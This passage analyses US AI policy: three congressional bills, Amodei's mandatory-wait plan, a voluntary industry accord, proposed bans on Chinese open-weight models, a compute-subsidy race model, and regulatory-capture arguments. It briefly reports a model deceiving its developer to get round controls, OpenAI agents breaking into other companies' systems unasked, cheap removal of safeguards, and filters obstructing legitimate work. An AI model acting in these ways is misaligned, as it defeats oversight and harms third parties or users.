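Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation.

Three major proposals were before Congress in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

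| Proposal | Status | What distinguishes it | Effect on a careless developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Not law | No binding federal safety standards | More exposure, but it keeps most of its saving unless the government blocks its model |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Not law | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Can't gain time by skipping the tests needed for approval |
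| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Pays for some harm to outsiders, and may gain less from speed |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and defined developers to include any entity in "interstate or foreign commerce", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the July version would also have licensed outside verifiers, let the Commerce Secretary suspend use of a model, even by the company that made it, and stopped states from passing new laws on the same subjects.

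The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also set an unusual standard for developers' precautions, which were acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. For example, a model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, would pass because its expected damage is $50 billion. An equally dangerous but less useful model might fail. This is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, but it permits more danger as models become more valuable, and developers have an incentive to be optimistic about the benefits.

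Its reporting rules were stricter. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the four events that counted as a critical safety incident required no harm. These included unauthorised access to a model's weights and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. Such rules would reveal near misses before anyone was hurt, but they are hard to apply to an open-weight model because access to its weights is never unauthorised and its developer can't monitor copies of the model.

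The SAFE AI Act's liability rule has a similar gap. It would cover unintended actions, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into other companies' systems without being asked, but it may not cover a model that does exactly what a criminal asks. Such misuse is where a developer that skips filters does the most damage. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft with a broader "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

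Whether the law holds the developer or the business using its model liable may matter less than one would expect. Tsoy extends the model of a chatbot provider and its clients by making the provider liable for accidents. The results are much the same as when the clients pay, because the two sides bargain over fees anyway. This applies to everyday errors, but in a catastrophe the liable company's wealth also matters, because it cannot pay more than it has.

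Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is how long the whole race lasts in Gan's main scenario.

### Amodei's plan and the White House Accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. Amodei opposes a general pause.

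A mandatory wait addresses the weakness of voluntary delays, which is that a developer that waits loses time to rivals that don't. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September, is voluntary and so leaves that weakness in place. As Gan notes, the accord acknowledges that turning its steps into law "may make sense" later. It doesn't require the companies to publish their audit results, so it does little to make safety visible to customers. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Amazon, which released its open-weight Ergo two months later.

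Audits could encourage developers to go faster. When Gan makes safety research more productive in his model of the race, the developers speed up, which cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk. A common rule on capability research slows the race in that model, and so does immediate publication of every capability finding, because no developer can then get ahead. Today's open-weight releases fall far short of that, since they come late and their developers keep some research private.

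For now, the federal government influences releases case by case. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress describes this as formalising government approval of frontier models, though review before release is officially voluntary under Executive Order 14409. Five Democratic senators complained in August that oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to Mark Warner's office (2026). Unpredictable review gives developers little incentive to be careful, because they can't get faster approval that way if they don't know what the reviewers want. It also mostly delays closed models from American companies, while a Chinese developer can publish its weights without asking the US government.

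### Purchasing rules

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. The chairs consider this use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, but these recommendations are not yet binding.

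The effect of such a ban would depend largely on its scope. Suppose a software company saves $1 million a year by using a Chinese model, and federal contracts account for 10% of its sales and $2 million of its profit. If the ban covers only the contract work, the company uses another model for that work and keeps about $900,000 of the saving. If the ban covers any company that uses a Chinese model anywhere, the company has to give up either the $1 million saving or the $2 million profit, so it drops the model.

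Officials would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Harvey built its legal model on Moonshot's Kimi K3, and a customer that buys Harvey's product may not know that.

The proposed ban would exclude models based on their origin, regardless of how careful their developers are. It would exclude Z.ai but not xAI, although the Future of Life Institute graded Z.ai higher. A Chinese developer couldn't get back into the federal market by testing its models better, so the ban would give it no reason to be more careful. The ban would still protect the sales of careful American developers, but it would also protect the sales of careless ones.

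A government purchasing rule that excluded models for failing safety tests would directly reward caution. It would also apply to foreign developers, because the government controls its own spending. Its value would depend on the quality of the tests and the government's motives. The Pentagon has already used its purchasing power against Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its model.

### Cheaper computing for careful developers

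A government could also try to help careful developers by changing what they pay for computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a mathematical model to find when this makes a race safer. In the model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and no one wins if there is a disaster.

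Performance, *p*, and safety, *s*, depend on the computing each receives (*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ):

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β and *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α / *p*^θ

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with computing, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety, *s*, is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance that it causes none.

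If computing becomes cheaper for everyone, developers buy more of it for both purposes. Doubling both amounts multiplies *s*, the odds of no disaster, by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the chance of no disaster starts at 90%. If θ is 1.5, doubling multiplies the odds by 0.84 and the chance falls to about 88%. If θ is 0.5, it multiplies them by 1.19 and the chance rises to about 91%. For identical developers, more expensive computing therefore makes the race safer only when θ is greater than α/β, and nobody knows the right value of θ for frontier AI.

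A subsidy to one developer works differently because it also changes that developer's position in the race. A moderate subsidy to the more careful developer can reduce safety by making its rival take less care in order to keep up. In one of Jensen and colleagues' examples, a subsidy halves one developer's computing price. When safety is very hard to combine with performance, giving no subsidy is safer than giving it to either developer.

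A very large subsidy has the opposite effect. The other developers become practically unable to compete, so the subsidised one can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap computing on safety. The chance of avoiding disaster then approaches 100%. This assumes the prize for winning is fixed. In practice, a developer with no close rival still earns more from a better model, so it might keep pushing performance.

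The result also depends on what makes a developer "careful". If the careful developer believes safety is difficult, its rival believes safety is trivial, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, then subsidising the careful developer is safer. If their beliefs are closer, the same subsidy often makes things worse. If the careful developer differs only in fearing a disaster more, subsidising its rival is safer in many cases, because the rival no longer needs to skimp on safety and the careful developer won't skimp much even when it falls behind.

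Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of values, so their findings are patterns in the results, not proofs. Developers in the model can't enter or leave the market, which is a serious limitation for a question about entrants. The subsidy also lowers the price of all computing. A grant for safety research alone would be a different policy, though a developer could take the grant and cut its own safety budget.

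American export controls resemble a subsidy to one side because they make computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers. Under the model, controls strong enough to end the competition could make the leaders safer, but weaker controls could lead Chinese developers to use less computing for safety.

### Whether safety rules are regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. The term describes an industry bending regulation to its own benefit, which here would mean leading developers seeking rules that raise their rivals' costs.

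Fixed compliance costs could help large developers by driving out smaller competitors. If audits, reports and lawyers cost every developer $20 million a year, the expense would be 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, but 20% of the revenue of an entrant that takes in $100 million. If a few entrants left the market as a result, Anthropic could gain far more than $20 million in sales. Tsoy also finds that minimum standards raise spending on safety, but that strict ones reduce profits and might drive a provider out of the market.

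One reply is that the main American proposals have targeted the largest developers. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, said it focused on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Amodei's plan would let the government block Anthropic's own training. Its mandatory wait would also delay the leaders. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would set them back 126 days, while Raschka found the best open-weight model trailing by only 93, so leaders that waited while their followers didn't could lose their lead.

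That reply is a strong answer to the charge that Amodei's plan is only a way to crush small rivals. It is weaker if the final law drops the exemptions or if the details favour methods Anthropic already uses. The House chairs' proposed ban is closer to raising rivals' costs than Amodei's plan is, since it would exclude some of the cheapest competitors whatever their safety record. The ban may still be justified on security grounds.

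Motives can't settle the matter, because a rule can be both profitable for incumbents and good for the public. The economist Bruce Yandle made this point in 1983 with the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers because the laws closed their legal competitors. Several kinds of evidence would say more about whether AI rules work mainly by protecting incumbents:

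- What the incumbents lobby for in private. Support for audits combined with opposition to liability would be suspicious, since a rich company has more to lose in court than a small one.
- Whether the burden follows the danger. A rule that treats a weak model from a startup like a model capable of serious cyberattacks protects incumbents without making anyone much safer.
- What happens afterwards. If entrants disappear and accidents don't become rarer, the rule mainly protected incumbents.

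Share prices could provide earlier evidence once more AI developers are listed. Barnett and King measured how chemical accidents affected competitors' shares, and researchers could similarly measure how AI developers' shares move on days when a bill advances. If incumbents' shares rose and those of entrants affected by the bill fell, that would suggest investors expected the bill to hurt competition. The evidence would be ambiguous, though, because careful developers' shares might also rise if the bill made an industry-wide accident less likely.

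### What regulators can enforce

An emergency order works well against a closed model because the developer can switch it off. For an open-weight model, the last good opportunity to intervene is before release. MONITOR's approval requirement applies then, but a foreign developer can publish the model from a country where the law has no force.

American law can extend to foreign developers, as the July FRONTIER Act did, but a fine is hard to collect from a company with no staff, sales or property in the country. The EU requires foreign developers of systemic-risk models to appoint a representative in the EU, which gives officials someone to contact, but a developer that gives its model away may have little reason to comply. Regulators have more power over companies that make money from the model locally. Hosts such as Fireworks and Amazon can't ignore an order to stop offering a model, and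 a large company that uses the model can be sued. Duties on hosts and business users would cover much of the commercial market, but not private copies held by criminals.

The EU's rules also have a gap for modified models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification took more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less, so a company could do it without taking on a provider's duties.

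Even lawful users may switch to unregulated models if rules make the regulated ones inconvenient. Suppose regulated models handle 90 million sensitive tasks a year and cause one serious harm per million, while unregulated models handle 10 million and cause ten per million. The total is 90 + 100 = 190 harms. A new rule that halves the rate for regulated models would cut the total to 145 if nobody switched. But each million tasks that moved to an unregulated model would add 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 harms, so the benefit would be gone once 45 / 9.5 ≈ 4.7 million tasks had moved, or about 5% of the regulated work.

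Security researchers seem the most likely to switch, because the leading American models' safeguards obstruct some of their legitimate work and Kimi K3's are weaker. If a rule gave vetted researchers access to less restricted models, as Anthropic does with Mythos, they would have much less reason to switch. A filter that refuses one ordinary request in 2,000 gives most other customers no reason to leave. Long delays and data-retention rules are more likely to drive them away, and those are also the precautions a developer would find hardest to keep while its rivals are exempt.
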